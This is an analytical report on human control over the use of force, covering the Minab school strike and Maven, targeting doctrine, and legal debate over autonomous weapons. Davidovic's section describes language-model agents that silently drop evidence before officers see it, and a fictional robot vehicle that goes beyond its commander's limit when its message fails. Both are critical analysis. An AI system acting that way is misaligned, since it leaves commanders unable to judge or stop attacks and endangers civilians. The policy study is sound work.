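# Human control over the use of force: transparency and legally binding rules

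## The question and its terms

Human control over the use of force is the principle that people, not machines, should decide whom and what an armed force attacks. It reached the diplomatic agenda in 2013 and 2014, when governments could foresee weapons that find and strike targets on their own. It now also applies to more ordinary attacks, because militaries use software to propose the targets that officers approve. Most governments accept the principle in some form, and the safeguard they offer most readily is transparency, which means systems that their own personnel can understand and some disclosure to outsiders. Critics reply that transparency is not enough without a rule obliging states to keep people in control of targeting. In November 2026, states gave a group of experts in Geneva two more years to work on an international instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding,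 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Much of what outsiders know comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, who spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still classified it as a Guard facility. The site went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. It then went through the military's usual stages of review.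 Staff had once needed hours for work on target lists that now took several minutes.

It is not public who approved the strike or what that person knew. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The available reporting does not establish that software decided by itself to hit a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes.

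If Cooper is right, an officer looked at a recommended target and approved it. For that approval to be a human decision rather than a countersignature, the officer would presumably need to know why the site was on the list and how old the record behind it was, and have the time and authority to refuse. The anonymous officials said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it. If someone approves a target believing that the software has already checked the file, it is hard to say that they have judged the target.

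### Terms

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without a person making a decision about that particular target. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explains. Diplomatic texts call such a weapon a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. It need not use artificial intelligence, and a drone whose crew picks the targets is not autonomous in this sense.

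The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and Maven is not one. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets might not cover an attack like the one on Minab, but a treaty requiring human control over all targeting would.

In this report, human control means that identified people can decide on an attack, limit its effects and stop it, with enough information and time to do so. These people include the operator, who activates or supervises a system or acts on its output, and the commander, who plans or orders the attack.

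International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to both kinds of system. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the Minab target. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether these duties also determine who, or what, must make these judgements.

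Diplomats often treat two kinds of transparency as one. Branka Marijan (2025) distinguishes them in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Internal transparency is how far a military's own operators, commanders and legal reviewers can understand and check a system. External transparency is what a state discloses about its systems and their use to other states, investigators or the public. In the Minab case, internal transparency covers whether the approving officer could see how old the intelligence record was. External transparency covers the disclosure of the Pentagon's report, which officials described for several months as almost complete and which nobody outside has seen.

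A legally binding rule is a treaty or domestic law that creates enforceable obligations. Political declarations and government policies may use the same words, but the governments that issue them can change them. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose binding protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new protocol.

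### The argument in five steps

The case for a binding rule runs as follows:

1. Human control over targeting is required.
2. Transparency helps people to exercise it.
3. Transparency does not oblige anyone to exercise control, and does not guarantee that they can.
4. Existing law and policy leave the obligation unclear, or leave governments free to revoke it.
5. States therefore need a binding rule that requires human control, with transparency supporting it.

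If "required" in the opening premise means that the law already demands human control, the premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is unclear. The argument works better if the requirement is moral or political. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross presented it that way in their joint appeal of October 2023, quoted in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They said that humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions and that states should urgently write new rules to that end.

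Transparency does not guarantee control. An officer who has one minute to approve forty targets has very little control, even if the display is perfectly legible. Given a whole day, the officer could exercise control, but might still approve the list without reading it if no rule required a review.

Recent American policy shows how a government can remove a safeguard. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and according to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. It is unclear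 whether a review would have caught the error, so the episode is better evidence that policy safeguards are fragile than that this one would have saved the school. Policy on military AI can change just as fast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new "acceleration" strategy by memo in January 2026, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts. States can also leave treaties, but that takes a formal and public act, which closing an office does not require.

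The list omits the assumption that a binding rule would change what armed forces do. The conclusion follows only if this is true, and someone who accepts all the listed premises can still doubt it.

### What opponents deny

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems, the British Ministry of Defence was unusually blunt in denying that the law requires human control. It wrote that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the principles of IHL appropriately. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, set this passage beside a minister's promise to Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. The two statements are compatible, because a government can keep control as a matter of policy while holding that the law would let it stop.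 This possibility worries advocates of a treaty. Article 36 objected to the doctrine because weighing civilian harm against military advantage has no calculable tipping point and calls for a moral judgement, which software testing cannot certify.

Others doubt that human control is as valuable as its defenders think. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who say human analysts caused the Minab error, either by missing changes visible in satellite images and public information about the school, or by failing to get that information into the targeting database. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that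 these had already caught anomalies. This is a fair objection to treating human review as reliable in itself, but a much weaker one to control as defined above, which includes adequate information. It would count against human control only if it implied that the machine should decide. An officer who is warned that a record is out of date has more control than one who is not, even if the warning comes from a machine.

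Human control also has a military disadvantage, because keeping a person in the loop loses at least some speed. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists speed, efficiency and fewer casualties among soldiers as the reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons.

Marijan reports a narrower challenge to the claim that transparency helps. Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in 2024 that explainability, the degree to which someone can give usable reasons for a particular output, serves designers and troubleshooters more than the people who deploy a system. It may even mislead those who deploy it, since a system that explains itself looks less likely to err. Wood holds that a commander needs to know when the system will work and when it won't. That is still a kind of understanding, so he rejects one form of transparency but not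 the broader premise. Marijan answers that investigators need some explainability after the fact, to establish whether a system malfunctioned or a person made a culpable choice.

Governments that resist a treaty more often dispute the claim that existing law is unclear than the claim that transparency alone does not guarantee control. The British minister Alistair Burt, for example, told Parliament in March 2013 that international humanitarian law as it stood was sufficient. Hardly anyone argues openly that transparency alone guarantees control, but governments differ on this point in what they are willing to sign.

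It is also possible to want more regulation and still doubt that everything should wait for a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that the debate has wrongly shrunk to whether to negotiate a binding treaty, when policymakers are weighing a range of scopes and legal forms. A SIPRI report (2025) likewise describes the task as balancing binding rules, political commitments and new governance frameworks.

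### Marijan's proposal

Marijan proposes a layered approach to the most worrying uses of military AI, especially decisions on the use of force. It would combine clear legally binding commitments, voluntary measures, and exchanges of information between states. In her view, transparency can supplement regulation but cannot replace it.

She reaches this conclusion from the limits of transparency. Nobody can trace how a deep neural network reached a given output, and the methods for explaining such networks yield only approximations. Conditions also change between testing and use. A reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine may behave unpredictably in a desert, and adversaries have a strong incentive to steer a conflict towards situations the system wasn't trained for. Secrecy further limits what outsiders can learn, though some of it is reasonable, since details of how a system works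 can help an enemy poison its data.

The passage closest to the five-step argument draws on a 2022 report by the US National Academies, which separates display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from explainability, which looks back at the reasoning behind an output. Marijan wants international regulation to require display transparency for decisions on the use of force, such as targeting. This would "supplement a legally binding requirement for human control over critical processes". Targeting is plainly one of these processes, but she doesn't list the others or specify what a person must be able to do to control them. A few months earlier, *Road Ahead on Autonomous Weapons* (Marijan 2024) had called for a binding instrument to ensure human control over the targeting of people and civilian infrastructure. Read literally, that would cover decision-support systems as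 well as autonomous weapons.

Her detailed recommendations mostly concern what militaries should do internally. They should document the data that goes into a system, and test civilian technology more stringently before adapting it for war. They should use a system only in the conditions for which its makers tested it, and have it recertified before using it elsewhere. Dedicated teams should monitor its performance in the field. Operators and commanders need training in how a system reaches its outputs and how its display may bias them towards a conclusion, and military hierarchies need to become more tolerant of people who question the system. Militaries should reassign responsibility whenever an update changes the system's behaviour. Suppliers should disclose known limitations, and militaries should be wary of suppliers' self-certification, which developers can game.

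She recommends that states agree on a binding instrument with clear red lines, possibly negotiated within the United Nations, and also hold less formal exchanges about policies, technical matters and ethical standards. The venues she suggests are the CCW, the international summits on responsible military AI, and a working group on accountability and transparency that Canada and Portugal lead under a US-sponsored political declaration of 2023. She also favours starting where the danger is greatest, for instance by limiting AI in nuclear weapons.

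Marijan expects states to run their certification privately and not to share how they do it, and she thinks outside evaluation is not possible in the near term. If so, other governments would have to take compliance with a duty of human control largely on trust, a problem the paper does not resolve. She hopes for "translucency" in the applications that matter most, which is probably realistic, but the binding rules would still depend on the weakest part of the proposal.

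### From 2013 to the guiding principles

The phrase that shaped the debate, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36's paper of April 2013. In the same month, UN expert Christof Heyns issued a report on lethal autonomous robotics, and a briefing in the British Parliament marked the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Stop Killer Robots, *United Kingdom debating killer robots*). Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks and named three minimum elements. First, the operator and those planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a specific object, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a person must initiate the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that one attack might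 include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before its meaning was settled. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were using it without the words "over individual attacks", so that it could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A study by the Australian Army Research Centre quotes a briefing in which Article 36 accepted "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful" for the same or similar concepts, with "judgement" or "involvement" as possible nouns. This flexibility was useful for campaigning but a problem for anyone drafting a legal obligation, because a commander who exercises appropriate judgement when deploying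 a weapon may have no control over what it strikes an hour later.

CCW states began expert meetings on the subject in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the discussions in 2017. In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and they refer to human responsibility and "human-machine interaction" without adopting Article 36's phrase. A year later, according to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), most participants agreed that control had to mean more than a last chance to abort an attack, but they still struggled to define the human role or identify which of the many decisions before a strike required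 it.

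## How an attack is decided and what controlling it involves

Most of the decisions that determine whom an attack will hit are made well before anyone fires. Armed forces call this process targeting. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, and the United States uses a similar cycle, but eight steps show more clearly where software is used: objective, identification, verification, estimate of civilian harm, choice of weapon, authorisation, strike and assessment. Staff don't always follow this order. For example, the expected harm depends on the weapon, so they may alternate between estimating harm and choosing a weapon.

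### From objective to assessment

A commander begins by deciding what the attacks should achieve, within limits that political leaders set. Under American doctrine, each target should have a causal link to an objective, partly because a badly informed strike can do strategic damage, for instance by killing civilians (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). Software can compare plans or split an objective into smaller tasks, but someone still has to decide what is worth attacking and why.

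Analysts then look for things whose destruction would serve the objective. Software can do most of the searching because it can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages faster than any team of people. The analyst decides whether the evidence is good enough. NATO defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective, and divides it into two components, function and location. At Minab, the attackers apparently had the target's location right but were wrong about its function.

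Verification should catch such errors. In NATO's process, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information behind a target. Operations staff then lead a validation to check whether the target still fits the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The commander or a delegate chairs the validation board, with support from a legal adviser. Software can compare a proposed target with the list of protected sites, or flag that the newest image in a file is ten years old. People decide whether a discrepancy matters and whether to send a drone for another look.

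Software can estimate civilian harm by modelling the blast and the buildings around it and multiplying by the number of people likely to be there, if good data on that number exist. The commander must then judge whether that harm would be excessive, and Article 36 argued that no calculation can settle this. The estimate can change with the choice of munition, angle and time of day. Software can rank these options, while a person decides whether to accept a lower chance of destroying the target in return for fewer expected deaths.

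When people say that a human decides on an attack, they usually mean that a human authorises it. A NATO commander's approval of a prioritised list of targets counts as a formal order to engage them. If staff can't reduce the expected harm to civilians, they put the options to the commander, who can cancel the attack. Commanders may delegate the authority to approve engagements, but under American doctrine, politically sensitive targets go to the defence secretary or the president. Software can assemble the file on a target and route it to the right officer. It could also approve the target, but then no person would have authorised that particular attack.

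Before the strike, a crew or operator may check that the target is still there and that no civilians have arrived, and then fire or abort. Software guides the weapon and, if the weapon is autonomous, also finds the target. Afterwards, staff assess the damage, track civilian casualties and decide whether to attack again. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, though images may not show who was inside a building.

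A case in the American doctrine shows how far these decisions can spread over time. In 2003 a task force in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains chose a target and tracked it long enough to establish a pattern of movement. Its staff warned friendly civilians by radio to stay away from the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. The crew made the last identification, but they could not have warned the civilians at that point, so someone had to think of the warning earlier.

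This case combined planning and improvisation, which NATO separates into deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers known targets that have gone through the full process. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or become urgent during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. An unexpected target still needs to be developed, validated and prioritized, but much faster. NATO accepts that commanders may have to take a higher risk with the most time-sensitive targets, so the temptation to automate is strongest when people have the least time to check the result.

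### Approving targets or setting limits

With a decision-support system, a person approves each target. The user of an autonomous weapon sets limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and authorises an attack on whatever the weapon finds within those limits. Israel's Harpy NG, for instance, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, so its user may not know what will be near the radar it hits.

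This changes what a person has to verify. An officer who approves an attack on a named building can ask who is inside, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to consider everything the weapon could hit in the area during the whole attack, and estimate the harm to civilians on that basis. The limits make this estimate possible and are also a means of control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), summarises a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI that groups the controls into three kinds. Some restrict the weapon, including its targets, range and operating time. Others concern the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The rest concern the user's ability to understand and supervise the weapon and to intervene.

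A limit on target type works well if sensors can recognise the type reliably. It therefore suits military radars, which emit distinctive signals, better than fighters who dress like civilians. A restriction to tanks does not protect a tractor that the software classifies as a tank, but a limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from such a mistake. Limits on area and duration keep the user's information current. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that none arrives is about 78 per cent during a 15-minute attack but only about one in 8,000 during a nine-hour attack, so in the longer attack the user should assume that civilians will come.

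The Dutch government has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. The ICRC adviser replies that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use, because the law calls for judgements about the circumstances of each attack. The Dutch view is plausible for a short strike on a warship in an empty sea, but much less so for a weapon that circles over a town all afternoon. The Royal Air Force faced this problem in practice in Afghanistan. Its Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement there, so in 2007 the service asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

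Approving each target does not always give more control. An officer who approves hundreds of addresses a day may know very little about any of them, while a user who sends an autonomous weapon against one type of radar, for ten minutes, over water, knows a good deal about what will happen.

### How long a review takes

In a hypothetical unit, software proposes 200 targets a day, and two reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. Together they have 960 minutes, or 4.8 minutes per target if they take no breaks and no target needs both of them. If the number of proposals doubles with the same staff, each target gets 2.4 minutes. If proper verification takes 20 minutes per target, they can verify only 48 targets a day.

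| Proposals per day | Minutes per review | Targets two reviewers can check | Reviewers needed to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.8 | 200 | 2 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 400 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | 48 | 9 |
| 400 | 20 | 48 | 17 |

A unit that needs 20 minutes per target and can't find seven more reviewers has to leave 152 of the 200 proposals alone or check some of them badly. It might give 40 targets the full 20 minutes and the other 160 one minute each, but then somebody has to choose which 40. If reviewers concentrate on the targets that the software marks as uncertain, a wrong target that it rates with high confidence gets only one minute. A target based on an old record could easily get a high rating if nothing in the database contradicts the record.

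Averages also hide how much targets differ, since a tank column in open desert should take less checking than a house. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) calls for realistic time standards in legal reviews of targeting software, but doesn't propose a figure. A single number would probably be wrong for most targets. A rule could instead forbid a unit to approve more targets than its staff can verify, so the number of reviewers would limit the number of attacks. Even with generous review times, reviewers may accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias.

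### When software plans the search

Reviewers also depend on which information the software shows them. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that they depend on it much more when the software is an agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. (The "kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again. It also keeps a memory of what happened before.

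In one of her examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software needed programmed goals and could not take on a new one during an operation. An agent could search all the available feeds, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and return a probable answer. While searching, it might send a drone for a closer look, discount a degraded sensor, or accept a lower level of confidence than usual because it has a record of tree shade altering a vehicle's colour. Analysts used to make these kinds of choices, or engineers fixed them in advance. With an agent, even an explicit rule about when to consult a person may depend on how the language model interprets it.

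Judgement thus moves to earlier stages. By the time an officer sees a proposed target, the agent has already settled which reports to trust and which to leave out. Davidovic argues that human judgement has to form part of the explanation of why an attack happened, and that a human's final approval doesn't achieve this. She gives the example of a police officer who hands a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but withholds a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but what the police officer left out explains why the suspect was wrongly charged.

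Davidovic's analogy is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than she wants. The person who withholds the evidence in her story is human, and commanders have always relied on subordinates who filter what they see. An agent filters faster and in greater volume, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for the filtering. A commander can question an analyst about a discarded report and discipline one who hid it. Davidovic doubts that people could supervise an agent in real time without the help of more software. She concludes that language-model agents that combine battlefield data for lethal operations are incompatible with human judgement. This seems right for an agent that drops evidence without reporting it, but is less convincing for one that has to pass on every sign of civilians.

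It is unclear how widely armed forces use such agents. She found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, is built around one. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, some rules that the language model doesn't interpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns against relying on human approval as the main safeguard. If she is right, a treaty that only requires a person to authorise each attack would not cover the stage at which agents most influence the choice of target.

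### Four accounts of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list four elements common to definitions of meaningful human control: informed and trained operators, a real opportunity to intervene, a predictable and reliable system, and a framework for accountability. The main accounts weight these elements differently and sometimes lead to different conclusions about the two arrangements.

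For each individual attack, Article 36 requires adequate information, a positive human action and accountability. With a decision-support system, the officer's click is the positive action. Whether the officer has adequate information depends on what they can find out in the available time, so 4.8 minutes might be enough for a tank but not for a house. With an autonomous weapon, the positive action is the launch. At that point the user can't know why the system will pick a specific object, which Article 36 counts as necessary information. A brief attack on a known group of vehicles could still meet the conditions, since one attack may include several objects. Nine hours of searching could not, unless "one attack" is defined so broadly that it covers almost anything.

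In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, neither of which mentions pressing a button or approving an attack. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human parts, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

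By this standard the Minab strike fails on tracking, no matter who approved it, because the presence of a school was a decisive reason not to attack and the process didn't respond to it. If the approving officer wrongly believed that the software checked for stale records, tracing is also in doubt. An autonomous weapon that responds only to radar signals fails on tracking over a town, because a school beside the radar makes no difference to its behaviour. The same weapon could satisfy tracking over empty sea, where that reason doesn't arise. This account explains better than Article 36's why human approval can be worthless. It is harder to turn into a rule, however, because tracking depends on how a system would behave in circumstances that may never have occurred. In principle, it also allows a machine that responds perfectly to moral reasons to kill without anyone's approval. People who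 think only a human may make that decision will reject this.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, start from what human control is for. It should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. They doubt that one formula fits every weapon and adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

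1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternatives and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks the target while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks the target without human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people have chosen in advance, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. Level 4 might be enough for purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms would need more control because their behaviour is harder to predict.

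Decision-support systems fall at level 2 or level 3, which are easy to confuse. An officer who picks five targets from a list of 50 is choosing, while one who has to work through all 50 by evening is approving, even if the screen looks the same. An autonomous weapon constrained only by preset limits is at level 5, which none of the proposed exceptions covers. An armed border sentry is hard to place in the scheme because it is defensive but shoots at people. Amoroso and Tamburrini put a South Korean model at level 3, and later narrowed the level 4 exception to defence against objects. The levels also don't cover time or understanding, so Amoroso and Tamburrini add separate requirements for training and for systems whose outputs people can interpret. Of the four accounts, theirs would be the easiest to write into a treaty, though states would have to negotiate the exceptions one by one.

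Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control of autonomous machines with command. Their approach resembles the "mission command" practised by many Western armies, in which a commander states the purpose and the constraints and lets subordinates work out the rest. They concede that mutual trust with a machine is not possible, but argue that direct control needs a communications link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Kate Devitt's earlier version of the idea, from 2023, was more cautious. A commander would issue advance directives that tightly limit what a system may do, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care.

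The command model has little bearing on decision-support systems, where a person already takes the decision it would delegate. It applies more readily to autonomous weapons, perhaps too readily. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it goes ahead without a reply. The commander approves afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as the model working as intended.

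It is sensible for an ambulance to treat its boundary this way, but a weapon that did so could leave the area its user had checked for civilians just when nobody could stop it. Command could still count as control over an attack if the limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements were fixed and the weapon stopped attacking when it could not stay within them.

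## Whether existing law already requires a human decision

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to choose or approve each target. Lawyers disagree about whether the general rules on attacks agreed in 1977 require it anyway. If they do, a new treaty would mostly write down a duty that armed forces already have. Otherwise, a government could leave the legal assessment of an attack to any machine that was good enough at it, unless a new rule prohibited this.

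### The rules on attacks

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that the user can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user can't limit as the law requires.

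Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature, while a hotel full of soldiers qualifies by its use and normally stops qualifying when they leave. If attackers doubt whether a normally civilian building is serving the enemy's war effort, they must presume that it isn't, and the article gives a school as one of its examples. This presumption only helps if somebody has a doubt, and a file that lists a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility without qualification gives them no reason to have one.

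The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison uses estimates made before the attack, so an attacker whose estimate was reasonable may have acted lawfully even if more people died than expected.

The precautions in Article 57 require those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

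The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but they are also bound by customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. According to the ICRC, the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary rules, which apply in civil wars as well. Its study of customary law lists distinction under Rules 1 and 7, proportionality under Rule 14 and precautions under Rules 15 to 21. Lawyers on the other side of the dispute about human judgement accept most of this. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, considers the second paragraph of Article 57, which contains most of the precautions, binding on every state.

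### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the Protocol, after which the campaign group is named, applies long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is less certain that customary law imposes the same duty. *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm's 2017 study for the Geneva Academy, says only that a corresponding duty "arguably" exists. In the United States, Pentagon policy separately requires weapons reviews.

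A reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon would be lawful in the circumstances in which the armed forces expect to use it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) argues that this requires the reviewer to be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. If nobody can, the paper says, its users cannot know what it will strike, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC thinks weapons whose machine-learning software changes their behaviour during an attack would probably fail this test. It also says a state must repeat the review whenever a modification alters how the weapon selects or engages targets.

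On this reading, existing law already requires considerable internal transparency. But Article 36 does not require external transparency, so a state need not publish its review or let anyone else check it. It is also unclear whether software such as Maven needs a review. A program that recommends targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, though a government could reasonably treat it as a means or method of warfare.

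### The case that a person must judge

The ICRC's first argument is that the law addresses people. States and armed groups are abstractions, so only human beings can apply the rules on their behalf, and Article 57 expressly addresses those who plan or decide upon an attack. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but people must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on, and they remain accountable for both judgements.

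A stronger argument rests on the kind of evaluation the law requires. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while the theft lasts. A soldier lowering a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Governments also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that such assessments depend on context and values and that nobody can reduce them entirely to a formula.

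Governments in the Geneva expert group agreed in 2019 that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. The ICRC notes that the group's 2023 report confirmed that control is needed for the same purpose. Because the group works by consensus, sceptical governments accepted these statements too. But the statements describe human judgement and control as a means to compliance, so a government can agree that it is necessary with today's weapons and still expect later ones to comply without it.

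The first argument shows who bears the duty, but that is not enough to support the ICRC's position, because a commander with a duty to verify a target may discharge it through a subordinate, a drone or a radar. The second argument depends on why the formula is impossible. If the reason is that software is not good enough yet, the objection may no longer hold once it improves. If weighing lives against military advantage is a moral judgement that only a moral agent can make, better software will not help, but a sceptic can ask where the Protocol says so.

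The ICRC says the user of an autonomous weapon must assess every possible strike before activating it, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. It doesn't claim that a person must approve each target. It accepts that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally under supervision and where no civilians are present.

### The case that only the result counts

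Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no requirement of human judgement. In his view, the rules require an analysis that a weapon may one day perform as well as a person or better. He therefore argues that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whether a person or a machine applies it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of implementing the law but should not be "an end in itself". He also draws on Masahiro Kurosaki, another lawyer, who regards the focus on humans as a product of history. Courts and armies have judged proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would do, but Kurosaki thinks this standard could be adapted to machines.

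The phrase "those who plan or decide" poses a difficulty. Jensen notes that during the negotiations, Switzerland and others feared it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted a single provision for all ranks, including a junior officer in close combat. Jensen infers that the duty also falls on commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle, so they remain accountable even when the weapon picks the target.

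This is a good answer to the worry about accountability, but it doesn't support the rest of his case. If the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, a person still has the duty, and the remaining dispute is over how much of the work the commander may leave to the weapon. The delegates were also arguing about which people the rule should cover, and that is little evidence that they meant to allow for something other than people.

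Jensen treats the open question about distinction and proportionality as mostly technical. A state may not field a system that can't apply these rules, and the weapons review should identify any such system. He quotes a serious objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says the law's terms are vague, perhaps on purpose, so that commanders can use their judgement and defend it later. A system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, which are almost impossible to produce for a term like "excessive". Jensen replies that such limitations are not a legal prohibition.

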